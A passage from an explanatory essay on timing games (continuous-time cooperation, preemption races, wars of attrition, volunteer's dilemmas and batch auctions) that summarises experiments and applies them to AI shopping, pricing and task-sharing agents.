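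Experience also led pairs to defect later, whereas in games with rounds people usually learn to defect earlier. In the 60-second games with a known ending, pairs that stopped cooperating for good did so about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games, but only 7 seconds before it in the last five. In the 20-second games, that time before the end fell from 7.4 to 3.8 seconds.

The incentive to defect doesn't explain why random endings reduced cooperation. If a game can end at any moment and lasts another 20 seconds on average, then with our payoffs and a 1-second lag, an agent that defects against a conditional cooperator can expect to gain about 4 points and lose about 114. The expected gain and loss are the same at every moment, so the agent never benefits from defecting.

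Bigoni and colleagues suggest that people learned more slowly under random endings. Some of these games lasted only a few seconds, so a player who defected from the start came out ahead before the other could retaliate, which made defection look better than it was. The differences between the groups fitted a simple model in which players repeat actions that have earned high payoffs.

To check this explanation, the researchers gave another group games that varied in length like the short random games, but told the players each length in advance. These players cooperated 57.1% of the time on average, about halfway between the other two groups with short games. Bigoni and colleagues conclude that the variation and the uncertainty both reduced cooperation, and that the uncertainty mattered more, although the raw averages don't clearly separate the two effects. Agents that learn by trial and error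 could be misled in the same way if they train on many very short interactions.

### Removing the lag altogether

People can't react instantly, so none of these experiments fully matched the theory of continuous time. Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, solved this problem by pausing the game. Two players had 60 seconds to enter a market. When one entered, the game froze for 5 seconds, and if the other entered during the freeze, the computer treated both entries as simultaneous. A player could therefore take a few seconds to respond without any delay in game time.

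If both players entered together, they earned the same amount, which rose and then fell with the time of entry. In the example in the instructions (Calford and Oprea, *Supplement*, 2017), each would get 20 points for entering at the start and about 36 for entering after 24 seconds. If one entered first, that player gained at the other's expense until the other followed. For example, if one entered at 10 seconds and the other at 14, the first earned 45 points and the second 26.

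Both players want to wait until their joint payoff is high, but each also wants to enter just before the other. If there is no reaction lag, entering first brings no advantage because the other player can follow at the same instant. Any lag gives the first to enter an advantage, and subgame-perfect equilibrium then predicts that players will behave as they would in a game with separate rounds.

Calford and Oprea found large differences between play in rounds and play with the freeze. Restoring natural reaction times made people behave much as they did in rounds, but only in some settings. Contrary to the equilibrium prediction, the size of the lag mattered. Longer lags moved behaviour towards that seen in rounds, and shorter lags moved it towards that seen with instant reactions. Calford and Oprea attribute this to strategic uncertainty, meaning players' doubt about what the other will do.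 A player who waits and misjudges the other loses less when the lag is short.

Calford (2016), whose doctoral thesis includes an earlier version of the study, explains that the experimenters varied the lag by changing the speed of the game clock. A half-second reaction takes up less of the game when the clock runs slowly. The effect of the lag therefore depends on its size relative to the length of the game. A trading program that reacts in a thousandth of a second has a long lag if the opportunity lasts two thousandths, while a human negotiator who replies the next day has a short one in talks that last a year.

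### Larger groups

Fast reactions help much less when more people have to cooperate. In *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had groups of two to nine people play in continuous time, with games ending at random after an average of 60 seconds. Everyone could see what share of the group was cooperating. The payoffs for full cooperation, full defection, defecting alone and cooperating alone were the same for every group size, so the temptation to abandon full cooperation didn't change.

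Average cooperation still fell from 57.2% in pairs to 13.2% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the session, but larger groups didn't. Groups of four or more typically lost nearly all their cooperation within the first minute of a game.

One reason is that a larger group is more likely to include someone who defects. Suppose each player has a 90% chance of being a conditional cooperator. A player in a pair can be 90% sure that its partner will cooperate, but a player in a group of nine can be only 43% sure that all eight others will (0.9⁸). If the rest respond to a single defector by defecting too, fast reactions only make cooperation collapse sooner. Retaliation also hurts everyone in the group, not just the defector.

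In separate sessions, Martínez-Martínez and Normann let people choose any level between full defection and full cooperation. These people cooperated much less than those who could choose only the two extremes, even though the intermediate levels might have let them build trust gradually.

In an earlier experiment, *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment*, groups of four decided how much to contribute to a shared fund over 10 minutes, either continuously or at 10 set times. Continuous time again made less difference than in two-player dilemmas, apparently because the players had trouble coordinating their contributions.

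### How fast monitoring helps sellers collude

Cooperation between players can harm people outside the game. Two competing sellers face a prisoner's dilemma if each would gain by undercutting the other but both earn more when both keep prices high than when both cut them. Cooperating then means keeping prices high at their customers' expense. A seller that cuts its price attracts extra customers only until its rival notices and matches the cut. Undercutting therefore becomes less profitable as sellers get faster at seeing and answering each other's prices.

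Friedman and Oprea give the example of ATPCO, a computerised fare system from the early 1990s that let airlines change their prices quickly and monitor their rivals'. According to the US Department of Justice, the system made it easier for airlines to cooperate on high fares, which cost consumers up to $2 billion. A public list of current prices can shorten sellers' reaction lag, even though it may seem to help customers.

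A known end date may not protect customers either. Bigoni and colleagues mention two shipping companies that raised their prices for crossing the English Channel when they were about to lose much of their business to the Channel Tunnel. If the companies had reasoned by backward induction, they should have competed harder as the end of their duopoly approached. The experiments suggest that this reasoning has little effect on behavior when rivals can respond quickly, though the companies may have had other motives, such as less fear that regulators would step in.

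Sellers can use fast reactions in this way only if they can see their rivals' actions clearly. A seller that sees only its own sales may not know whether an hour of low sales was due to chance or to a rival's secret discount. Bigoni and colleagues point to a theoretical result by Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in which such uncertainty can make collusion impossible when firms act frequently. Hiding individual prices or quantities from competitors could therefore do more to prevent collusion than limiting how often sellers can change them.

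Pricing software can react faster than any person in these experiments, which leaves even less to gain from undercutting a rival. But the human players tolerated small losses and learned from repeated games, and software may do neither. A program that maximises its profit exactly might undercut a rival to gain a fraction of a cent, and set off the retaliation that people mostly avoided. A seller run by a language model may also be slow. If it takes 10 seconds to read a rival's price and choose its own, then in our 60-second game a rival could profit by defecting at any time in the last 16.7 seconds.

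## Games in which acting first pays

In a preemption game, each player gains by acting just before the other. If both know this, each keeps planning to move a little earlier than its rival, and they can end up acting long before either would like. Stock traders spend heavily on speed for this reason, and AI shopping agents that accept the first offer they receive could lead sellers to compete on speed in a similar way.

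### How undercutting uses up the prize

Each player wants to be first whenever L(t), the payoff for leading at time t, is higher than F(t), the payoff for following.

Suppose two companies' agents are each preparing a product for the same small market, and the first to launch takes all of it. Preparation improves the product, but demand eventually fades, so launching first in week t is worth 10t − t². The other agent then drops its project and gets 9 from other work, regardless of when the first launch happens. If both try to launch at the same moment, a coin toss decides which one does.

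An agent without a rival would launch at t = 5 and get 25. If two agents both plan to launch then, each gets either 25 or 9, for an average of 17. But an agent that launches at 4.9 gets 24.99 for certain. Its rival would then do better to launch at 4.8, and this undercutting continues back to t = 1, where the first to launch gets 10 − 1 = 9. Launching any earlier would give an agent less than the 9 it gets by letting the other go first, so the undercutting stops there and both agents get 9.

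In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) model two firms choosing when to adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. The first adopter earns extra revenue until the second follows, but the threat of preemption makes it adopt so early that the high cost cancels out this advantage. The two roles are therefore equally profitable, a result known as rent equalisation.

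The size of the loss depends on how often the agents can act. Suppose they can launch only at regular intervals, starting from t = 0:

| Time between chances to launch | Both try to launch at | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | t = 5 | 17.00 |
| 1 week | t = 2 | 12.50 |
| 0.1 weeks | t = 1.1 | 9.40 |
| 0.01 weeks | t = 1.01 | 9.04 |

If the agents can launch only at weekly intervals, for example, an agent that expects a tie in week 3 would average 15 by waiting, so it prefers to launch alone in week 2 and get 16. Its rival reasons in the same way, so they tie in week 2. Neither wants to go earlier, because an agent launching alone in week 1 would get only 9. Agents have less room to undercut each other when their chances to launch are further apart.

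Even when acting first is an advantage, preemption isn't inevitable. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preempting is small enough, the two firms can also wait and adopt late, which is better for both. In our example, suppose the agents could get 30 each by launching together in week 12. Neither could get more than 25 by launching first, so an agent that trusted the other to wait would wait too. Rent equalisation doesn't generally hold in games with more than two firms.

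### Why continuous time is delicate

The coin toss hides a problem that appears if agents launching at the same time instead confuse customers and each get 0. Then only one of them should launch at t = 1. But L is rising at that point, so that agent would rather wait a moment, unless its rival would launch as soon as it hesitated. The rival can't do so in continuous time, because there is no next moment.

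Randomising over launch times doesn't help. An agent that waits briefly gains from the rise in L but risks losing L − F if the other launches. For waiting to be no better than launching, the rival must launch at a rate of at least

L′(t) / (L(t) − F(t)) = (10 − 2t) / (10t − t² − 9),

where L′ is the speed at which L is rising. The rate is about 10 per week at t = 1.1, 100 at t = 1.01 and 1,000 at t = 1.001. Added up from t = 1 onwards, it is infinite, so the rival would be certain to launch at t = 1 itself. That would cause the collision that both agents want to avoid.

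Fudenberg and Tirole's solution treats each instant as if it contained an endless series of rounds. In each round, each agent launches with probability

α = (L − F) / (L − S),

where S is the payoff if both launch. At t = 2, for example, L is 16, so α is 7/16. If the rounds continue until somebody launches, each agent has a 36% chance of launching alone, and there is a 28% chance of a collision. The average payoff is 0.36 × 16 + 0.36 × 9 + 0.28 × 0, which is 9 again. As t approaches 1, α shrinks to zero and collisions disappear, leaving each agent with an even chance of going first.

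Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, proved that this is a sound description of very short rounds. For any division of time into steps, Fudenberg and Tirole's model has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both firms use the same strategy, and as the steps shrink, its outcome approaches the one they found. In other equilibria, the firms take turns being ready to adopt, and the outcome can depend on how time is divided and whose turn comes first, however short the steps are.

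### What rivals don't know about each other

In the launch game, each agent knows that the other is as eager as itself. Doubt about this weakens the incentive to act early. Suppose there is a 1/4 chance that the other agent is a copier, which never launches first. An agent that waits until t = 5 now gets 25 if its rival is a copier. If everyone else launches earlier, it averages

1/4 × 25 + 3/4 × 9 = 13.

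It can also get 13 for certain by launching at about t = 1.54. In equilibrium, the agents that aren't copiers choose their launch times at random between those two, so that each averages 13 whichever time in that range it plans to launch. This is more than the 9 each would get if they knew there were no copiers.

A rival's position can also change in secret. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models patent races in which competitors' private information changes over time, for instance as they improve their inventions. A firm in such a race has to guess why its rival hasn't filed a patent yet. The rival may have little to file, which makes waiting safer, or it may be holding back a strong invention to improve it further.

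In *Preemption Games*, Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) studied private costs in theory and in a laboratory experiment. Three investors watch the value of an opportunity move up and down at random, with an upward trend. The first to invest receives the current value minus a cost that only that investor knows, and the others get nothing. The opportunity can vanish at any moment. In the experiment, costs ranged from 50 to 80 points, with every value equally likely.

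An investor with a cost of 50 and no rivals should wait until the value reaches 75 in one version of the experiment and 90 in the other. With two rivals, an investor with cost C should wait until the value reaches slightly less than (2C + 80)/3, so the threshold for a cost of 50 is at most 60. As in a sealed-bid auction, holding out for more profit reduces the chance of winning. Investors can still make some profit because they don't know one another's costs. If all three had the same cost and knew it, they would undercut one another until investing barely covered the cost.

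The researchers tested this with 72 students. The students didn't learn whether a rival had invested until the round was over, and their rivals changed from round to round. In the 2008 working paper, Anderson and colleagues give these estimates of the median value at which people invested:

| Version | Alone | With two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth, likely to vanish sooner | About 80 | 66 or 67 |
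| Slower growth, likely to last longer | About 87 | 66 or 67 |

As the theory predicts, the difference between the two versions affected people investing alone but not people with rivals, whose main risk was that a rival would invest first. Competition made people invest too early, but the opportunity usually went to the person who could profit most from it. The investor with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5% of the time.

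People with rivals also became less patient with experience. By one estimate, they at first waited for a profit of 7 or 8 points, then lowered that threshold by 0.1 to 0.2 points per round. In the continuous prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, experienced pairs learned to defect later. One likely reason is that those players could respond to a defection, whereas an investor who had lost the opportunity could do nothing about it.

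### AI buyers that take the first offer

Sellers face a preemption game if their customers buy from whoever answers first. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a simulated market they built at Microsoft. Each customer had an AI agent that could search for businesses, send messages and pay. Each business had an agent that answered questions and sent order proposals listing items and prices. One version of the market was for Mexican restaurants and the other for building contractors, and all customers and businesses were invented.

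A customer might want a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent was told to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. The search results showed names and descriptions, but the agent usually had to ask about prices and amenities. The researchers ran the market with several commercial models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with smaller open models from OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family. The developers of the commercial models have since released newer ones.

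The researchers looked for two kinds of order effect. To test whether the order of search results mattered, they listed three identical businesses and varied only their positions. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small Qwen3-4B favoured the third position, choosing it 57.1% of the time for restaurants and 66.7% for contractors.

The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect:

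| Model and setting | Chose first proposal | Chose third proposal |
|---|---|---|
| All models, range | 60–100% | Mostly near 0% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in some conditions | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, contractors (the most even result) | 60% | 13.3% |

Bansal and colleagues summarise this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. The figure is the ratio of how often agents chose the first proposal to how often they chose the third, and it was only 4.5 for GPT-4.1 with contractors. It doesn't measure how much quality a buyer would give up for a faster answer. That would require making the late offers better by known amounts and seeing when the agents switched. The researchers report no such test, and they don't explain how they set the order of the proposals.

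If the three offers were equally good, the customer lost nothing by taking the first. But there is indirect evidence that the habit can harm customers. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses, received poor proposals early and accepted them. The longer lists may simply have confused the models, though, since most of them still contacted only a few businesses.

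### Bias in the buyer, or a real reward for speed

For a seller, the reward for speed is real whatever its cause. If a fast answer wins the order, a restaurant gains more from a quicker agent than from better food, and its rivals have to respond in kind. For the customer, it matters why the agent stopped at the first offer:

- Waiting may be costly, because the customer is hungry or the offer is about to expire. Taking the first good offer is then sensible.
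- The agent may stop looking once it has something acceptable. It would choose better if it had all the offers before it had to decide.
- The agent may favour whatever it reads first, even with all the offers in front of it.

Bansal and colleagues favour the second explanation. Their list test is also evidence against the third for the strongest models, which weren't swayed by position in the search results. But *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), which measures how much extra an AI shopper will pay in response to marketing cues, reports a strong primacy bias, a tendency to favour whatever comes first. It concludes that any test based on agents' choices must control for this bias. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats the first-proposal effect as an obstacle to measuring preferences, since one can't tell what a model prefers until it stops responding to order.

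Making the first offer can also help when agents aren't racing. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), AI buyers got lower prices on average when they made the opening offer than when the seller did, and higher opening prices from sellers generally led to higher final prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in a market where agents post offers to buy and sell. The opening offers from the side that moved first varied widely, but the other side's opening offers clustered around the first one, although no rule required this. In these cases, the advantage comes from influencing the other side's expectations, so a faster connection helps only if it determines who makes the first offer.

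Training may make agents more patient. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained AI seller faced three buyers whose opening bids were almost the same. It pursued the highest bidder, who had offered $10.50, and never discovered that another buyer had a much larger budget. After training, the seller first asked all three for the full list price and watched how they responded. The untrained seller read too much into the size of an early bid, not its arrival time, but gathering information from everyone before choosing would help with either mistake.

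### Replacing the race with an auction

A market can remove most of the reward for speed by collecting offers over an interval and treating them as simultaneous. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed this for stock exchanges in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*.

Most exchanges trade continuously and process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell, offers a share at $100.01. Public news then raises its value to $100.10. The market maker rushes to cancel the offer while four other traders rush to buy at the old price. If all five are equally fast, the market maker's message has a 1/5 chance of arriving first. It loses 9 cents with probability 4/5, or 7.2 cents on average. To cover such losses, it has to charge everyone more, including investors who have no interest in speed.

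Any trader who becomes slightly faster than the others can win every one of these races until the rest catch up, so each has a reason to invest in speed. Budish and colleagues found that this competition raised the speed needed to seize the opportunities without reducing their size or frequency. Their main example is a pair of securities that track the same US share index. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, while the typical profit per unit traded barely changed.

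Under their proposal, the exchange would hold an auction at regular intervals, such as every tenth of a second. It would gather all the orders that arrived during the interval, find the price at which supply meets demand, and carry out every trade at that price. This changes the race in two ways.

First, a small lead in speed rarely matters. Suppose one trader is 0.1 milliseconds faster than the rest. In a 100-millisecond interval, everyone has time to respond to news that arrives in the first 99.9 milliseconds. The fast trader has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds, which is 1/1,000 of the interval.

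Second, traders who want the same underpriced share have to outbid one another. If the market maker hasn't cancelled its offer, their bids push the price up towards $100.10, so the market maker loses little or nothing. Under continuous trading, the first buyer would have paid $100.01 and kept the difference.

Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill later measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used message records from the London Stock Exchange, which include the attempts of traders who arrived too late. For shares in the FTSE 100 index, they found about one race per minute per share, typically decided within 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 20% of trading volume. Each was worth very little, but they estimated the total at around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They also estimated that removing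 the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. All these figures are based on continuous trading, not on results from an exchange that switched to batches.

An AI shopping agent could apply the same idea by asking several businesses for proposals, waiting a minute and comparing everything it has received. A business that answers in 2 seconds would then have no advantage over one that takes 20, except perhaps a better place in the list. If the agent favours whatever it reads first, it should also shuffle the proposals so that this bias doesn't reward speed. The agent may still choose a worse offer because it read it first.

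### Objections to batching

The most obvious drawback is delay. An order that arrives at a random time in a tenth-of-a-second interval waits 50 milliseconds on average, which hardly matters to someone saving for retirement but can matter to a trader who needs to buy in one market and sell in another at the same moment. A minute's wait is harmless when ordering dinner but too long when a pipe has burst. The interval should be long compared with the differences in speed it is meant to neutralise, but short compared with the time in which the offers lose their value.

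Batching is also harder to introduce if **other venues keep trading continuously**. Prices there can move while orders wait for the next auction, so a trader who wants an immediate and certain result may prefer to trade there. Exchanges that earn money by selling faster connections also have little reason to make those connections less valuable. An AI buyer can batch offers more easily because it decides for itself when to stop collecting them. But a business with other customers may not keep its offer open, and the last table or the only free plumber may go to a buyer that accepts at once.

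The third objection is that batching only **moves the race to the end of each interval**. Traders may still wait until the last possible moment to use the latest news, and the fastest can wait longest. If orders stay hidden until the auction, this helps only with news from the final fraction of a millisecond, but if orders are visible, the fastest trader regains a real advantage, like a last-second bidder in an open online auction.

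## Waiting games

In a waiting game, each player gains if another acts first. An agent may hold out for a rival to withdraw, leave a chore to somebody else, or let others try a risky option before it does. Waiting can be the best choice for every agent and still use up everything they stood to gain. In DPBench, for example, dining philosophers that kept choosing to wait got stuck even though they shared a goal.

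### The war of attrition

In a war of attrition, players lose more the longer they wait, and the last to give up wins the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith analysed such contests between animals in the 1970s, and economists have since applied the idea to strikes and to firms in shrinking markets.

Suppose two agents have each requested sole use of the same machine. The machine is worth V points to each agent, and each pays c points per minute in idle fees until one withdraws. The agent that withdraws gets nothing, and neither can recover its fees.

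If both planned to withdraw after 5 minutes, either would do better by waiting a moment longer, and the same is true of any other shared plan. Two agents that use the same strategy must therefore randomise. Let h be the rate at which the other agent gives up, so that it withdraws within the next short interval dt with probability h·dt. Waiting through that interval costs c·dt and wins V with probability h·dt. An agent is willing to randomise only if these balance:

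V × h = c, so h = c/V.

Each agent gives up at a rate of c/V per minute, so the contest ends at a rate of 2c/V and lasts V/(2c) minutes on average. Waiting costs the two agents 2c per minute combined, so their total cost averages 2c × V/(2c) = V, the whole value of the prize.

If the machine is worth 12 points and the fee is 1 point per minute, each agent gives up at a rate of 1/12 per minute. The contest lasts 6 minutes on average, and the two agents' fees total 12 points on average. Each agent's average net gain is therefore 0, the same as if it had withdrawn at once.

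The contest also doesn't become more likely to end as it goes on. Agents that have already waited 10 minutes still expect to wait another 6, because they can't recover the fees they have paid. In 14% of cases the contest lasts more than 12 minutes, by which time each agent has spent more than the machine is worth.

*Symmetric Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games* (Steg, 2018) extends the analysis to payoffs that change unpredictably, as when two firms are deciding whether to leave a declining market. Neither firm leaves while it expects to gain by staying. Once they expect to lose by staying, each leaves at a rate that gives the other just enough chance of a monopoly to offset the expected loss.

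### Why one agent may give up at once

The war of attrition also has equilibria with no waste. Suppose Agent 1 plans to wait at least 12 minutes and Agent 2 withdraws immediately. Agent 2 can't gain by staying, because outlasting Agent 1 would cost at least as much as the machine is worth. Agent 1 gets the machine without waiting. The reverse is also an equilibrium.

As Steg points out, the players must settle these roles before the game starts, or they still have a conflict over who gives way. A convention based on any difference both agents can see may settle the roles. For example, the agent that sent its request later could be the one to withdraw.

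In the mixed equilibrium, the agent that loses less by waiting is more likely to give up first, although it might seem the natural winner. Suppose the prize is worth 12 points, and Agent 1 loses 1 point per minute of waiting while Agent 2 loses 2. Each agent's rate of giving up has to make the other indifferent between waiting and giving up, so Agent 1 gives up at a rate of 2/12 per minute and Agent 2 at a rate of 1/12. Agent 1 therefore gives up twice as fast and wins only a third of the contests.

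A little doubt about the other agent reverses this. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of a fault that prevents it from ever withdrawing. The longer an agent stays, the more likely it is to be faulty, and a working agent should withdraw once it is sure its rival never will. In equilibrium, both agents must reach that certainty at the same moment.

At the rates above, the probability that Agent 1 is still waiting falls from 100% to 1% in 27.6 minutes. Agent 2 gives up at half the rate, so its probability falls only by a factor of 10 in the same time. To end at 1%, it has to start at 10%, so Agent 2 withdraws at the beginning with probability 90%. If the chance of a fault is 0.01%, this rises to 99%. Even a small chance of a fault is therefore enough to make the agent with the higher waiting cost give way almost every time.

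### Waiting for a volunteer

Sometimes all the agents are waiting for someone else to do a job. In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, one volunteer is enough and everyone decides simultaneously. Suppose several agents notice that a shared server has failed. Each gains b if anyone restarts it, but whoever restarts it loses k.

An agent that restarts the server gets b − k. If each of N agents stays out with probability q, an agent that stays out gets b unless the N − 1 others all stay out too. The two choices are equally good when qᴺ⁻¹ = k/b. The probability that nobody acts is therefore

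qᴺ = (k/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, this gives:

| Number of agents | Each acts with probability | Nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

Adding agents makes it less likely that anyone restarts the server. In very large groups, the probability that nobody acts approaches k/b, or 20%.

If the agents can see that nobody has acted yet and can still act later, the game becomes a war of attrition in which the prize is avoiding the job. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, analysed this problem for people who know only their own costs. Those with low costs have the least to gain by holding out, so they act sooner. The longer nobody acts, the higher everyone's cost is likely to be, and the person with the lowest cost eventually volunteers.

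Suppose two agents each lose 1 point per minute until the server is running. Restarting it costs each agent a private amount between 0 and 12, with every value equally likely. If all agents with costs below k would have acted by now, the other agent's cost lies somewhere between k and 12. The probability that it lies in the next small band, of width dk, is dk/(12 − k). An agent with cost k saves k if the other agent acts, so it is willing to wait k·dk/(12 − k) minutes while that band passes. Adding up the bands from 0 gives its total waiting time:

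12 ln(12/(12 − k)) − k.

An agent with a cost of 3 waits 27 seconds, one with a cost of 6 waits 2.3 minutes, and one with a cost of 9 waits 7.6 minutes. The server is down for 2 minutes on average, and the restart costs an average of 4. If both agents were known to have a cost of 6, the delay would average 3 minutes in the symmetric equilibrium, and the restart would cost 6. Private costs therefore shorten the delay in this example. Larger groups also help, unlike in the one-shot dilemma. With ten agents, the average delay falls to about 1 minute, because at least one of them probably has a very low cost.

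### Waiting to learn from others' choices

Agents may also wait because they could learn something from another's choice. In Chamley and Gale's (1994) model, investors each receive an opportunity to invest, which is itself a sign of good times. Each would profit on average by investing at once, but might do better by first seeing how many others invest. Lecture notes from Ohio State University set out the model and its equilibrium, which readers can work through with two agents.

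Suppose two companies' agents are each deciding whether to switch to a new data provider, which is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. An agent that switches gains 40 points if the provider is reliable and loses 60 if it isn't. Each agent runs a private test, which the provider passes with probability 0.7 if it is reliable and 0.3 if it isn't. An agent never switches if the provider fails its test.

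After a pass, the provider has a 70% chance of being reliable, so switching at once gains 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 on average. If the agent knew the other test had passed too, the chance would rise to 84% and switching would gain 24.5 on average. If it knew the other test had failed, the chance would be 50% and switching would lose 10 on average.

Suppose delay reduces later payoffs by 10%, and an agent whose test has passed switches at once with probability s. The other agent's test has passed with probability 0.58, so waiting to see whether it switches is worth

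0.9 × 0.58 × s × 24.5 ≈ 12.8s.

If the other agent is certain to switch after a pass, waiting is worth 12.8, more than the 10 from switching at once. But if both wait, neither learns anything. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent switches at once with probability s, and waiting is worth the same as switching. So 12.8s = 10, and s is about 0.78.

Each agent then averages 10, the same as it would get if it couldn't observe the other. In Chamley and Gale's model, the loss from delay in general cancels the gain from learning. Delay can also lead to the wrong decision. When both tests have passed, there is a 5% chance that both agents wait. Each then takes the other's inaction as bad news and rejects a provider that is 84% likely to be reliable.

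In a very large group, hardly anyone invests at first. Once enough agents have invested for the rest to work out the true conditions, investment either surges or collapses. If agents lose very little by waiting, they almost never make a bad investment, but they may all miss a good one.

This assumes that an agent's payoff doesn't depend on what others do. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) considers two firms that can learn from each other but can also win a larger market share by investing first. The firms face a war of attrition if the advantage of learning is greater, and a preemption game if the advantage of investing first is greater.

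### Agents that start work at the last moment

Agents may also put off work when waiting carries no penalty. In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith (2025) define a labour game as a shared task that needs U units of work within T steps. At each step, all agents simultaneously choose to work or idle. An agent incurs a cost for each unit of work it does, and every agent incurs a larger cost if the task isn't finished in time. An agent's labour capacity is the most work it would be willing to do to avoid failure, which equals its cost of failure divided by its cost per unit of work.

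They prove that a self-interested agent that knows nothing about the others' incentives and has a capacity of at least U starts as late as it can while still finishing the task. Suppose a task needs 3 units of work within 10 steps, each unit costs the agent 1, and failure costs it 5. The agent's capacity is 5, so it would rather do all the work than fail. It idles for the first 7 steps and works in the last 3, for a total cost of 3. Starting earlier wouldn't reduce that cost, while waiting gives others a chance to do some of the work. If another agent does one unit in step 4, the first agent idles for 8 steps and does only 2 units.

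The theorem assumes that working reduces an agent's payoff by the same amount in every step, that nobody benefits from finishing early, and that work never fails. An agent that starts in step 8 has no spare step if an attempt fails, so a designer who copied this rule would make the task fragile.

Schiavone and colleagues also conclude that an agent never contributes if its capacity is below U. Suppose two agents share a task of 3 units, and each has a failure cost of 2.5. If one did 2 units and the other did 1, both would be better off than if the task failed. But neither starts, because neither would do all 3 units alone and its work would be wasted without help. This conclusion depends on what the agents expect, however. If each were confident that the other would do its share, doing its own share would be its best reply, and the split would be an equilibrium.

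The researchers tested their account with four agents that learned by trial and error from rewards, each with its own neural network. Tasks needed 10 to 12 units of work within 12 to 16 steps. Two of the agents had a capacity of 12, so either could have done any of the tasks alone. The other two had capacities of 6 and 2.

After about 10,000 games, the two capable agents each did about half the work, and the others contributed less than one unit per game on average. The group rarely failed. If the capable agents had worked together from the start, they could have finished in about half the available time, but they learned to use nearly all of it.

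The researchers tried to remedy this by reducing the cost of each agent's first unit of work by 90%. A first unit shows the others that an agent is willing to help, and the reduction lets less capable agents give that signal. These agents then contributed about one unit per game, and the work was more evenly spread, but the group still finished at the last moment.

When all the agents knew one another's costs, the agent with a capacity of 6 did much more, but the group failed more often. Schiavone and colleagues suggest that full information turned the task into a game of Chicken, in which each capable agent could wait for the other to act. The tests show that trained agents can learn to procrastinate in a simple game. They are weaker evidence about language models, because they used small networks that took only a few numbers as input, and language models may start with habits of their own.

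### An experiment with the option to wait

Waiting can also help players coordinate if it shows how much each of them wants something. In *Cooperation through Coordination in Two Stages*, Kaplan, Ruffle and Shtudiner (2018) tested this with students in Israel, who played 60 rounds with the same partner. In each round, each player privately received a random number from 1 to 5 and decided whether to enter or stay out. A player who stayed out earned nothing, and a player who entered alone earned their number. If both entered, each earned a third of their number.

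Entering always earns a player more points in a single round. But if both players always enter, they average a combined 2 points per round, compared with 3 if they take turns. Ideally, the player with the higher number would enter alone, but neither knows the other's number.

The researchers compared three versions of the game. In the first, the players chose simultaneously. In the second, each could enter, stay out or wait without penalty, and a player who waited saw the partner's decision before making a final choice. In the third, one player always chose first and the other saw that choice.

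The option to wait lets a pair sort themselves by number. If both enter at once with a 5, stay out with a 1 and wait with anything in between, a player who waits can do the opposite of a partner who has already decided. If both wait, they can take turns. A pair that does this averages about 3.5 points per round. The actual results were much less cooperative:

| Result | Simultaneous | Option to wait | Fixed order |
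|---|---|---|---|
| Only one entered, with the higher or an equal number | 36.4% | 38.5% | 41.8% |
| Only one entered, with the lower number | 2.5% | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| Both entered | 52.4% | 57.1% | 53.8% |
| Neither entered | 8.7% | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| Average earnings per pair | 163.2 | 167.9 | 170.2 |

Both two-stage versions nearly eliminated rounds in which nobody entered, and the better-placed player entered alone slightly more often. Average earnings rose a little, but only the difference between the fixed order and simultaneous play was statistically significant.

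Almost all pairs in the simultaneous version earned between 140 and 180 points, while pairs with the option to wait earned from about 125 to 216. Half of the pairs that could wait earned less than the average simultaneous pair. The most successful pairs usually waited only with a 2 or 3, and stayed out if their partner had entered. In the least successful pairs, players who had waited and then seen their partner enter still entered 68% of the time with a 1, and every time with a 4 or 5.

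For five or six people, the strategy that best matched their first choices was to wait, whatever their number. They departed from it in about a quarter of rounds, but eventually entered 98% of the time. Kaplan and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to disguise uncooperative play. If so, it didn't work, because their partners entered 90% of the time and both sides did badly. The experiment didn't measure the players' motives, but the results show that players can use a chance to react for retaliation as well as for coordination.

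### When waiting earns money

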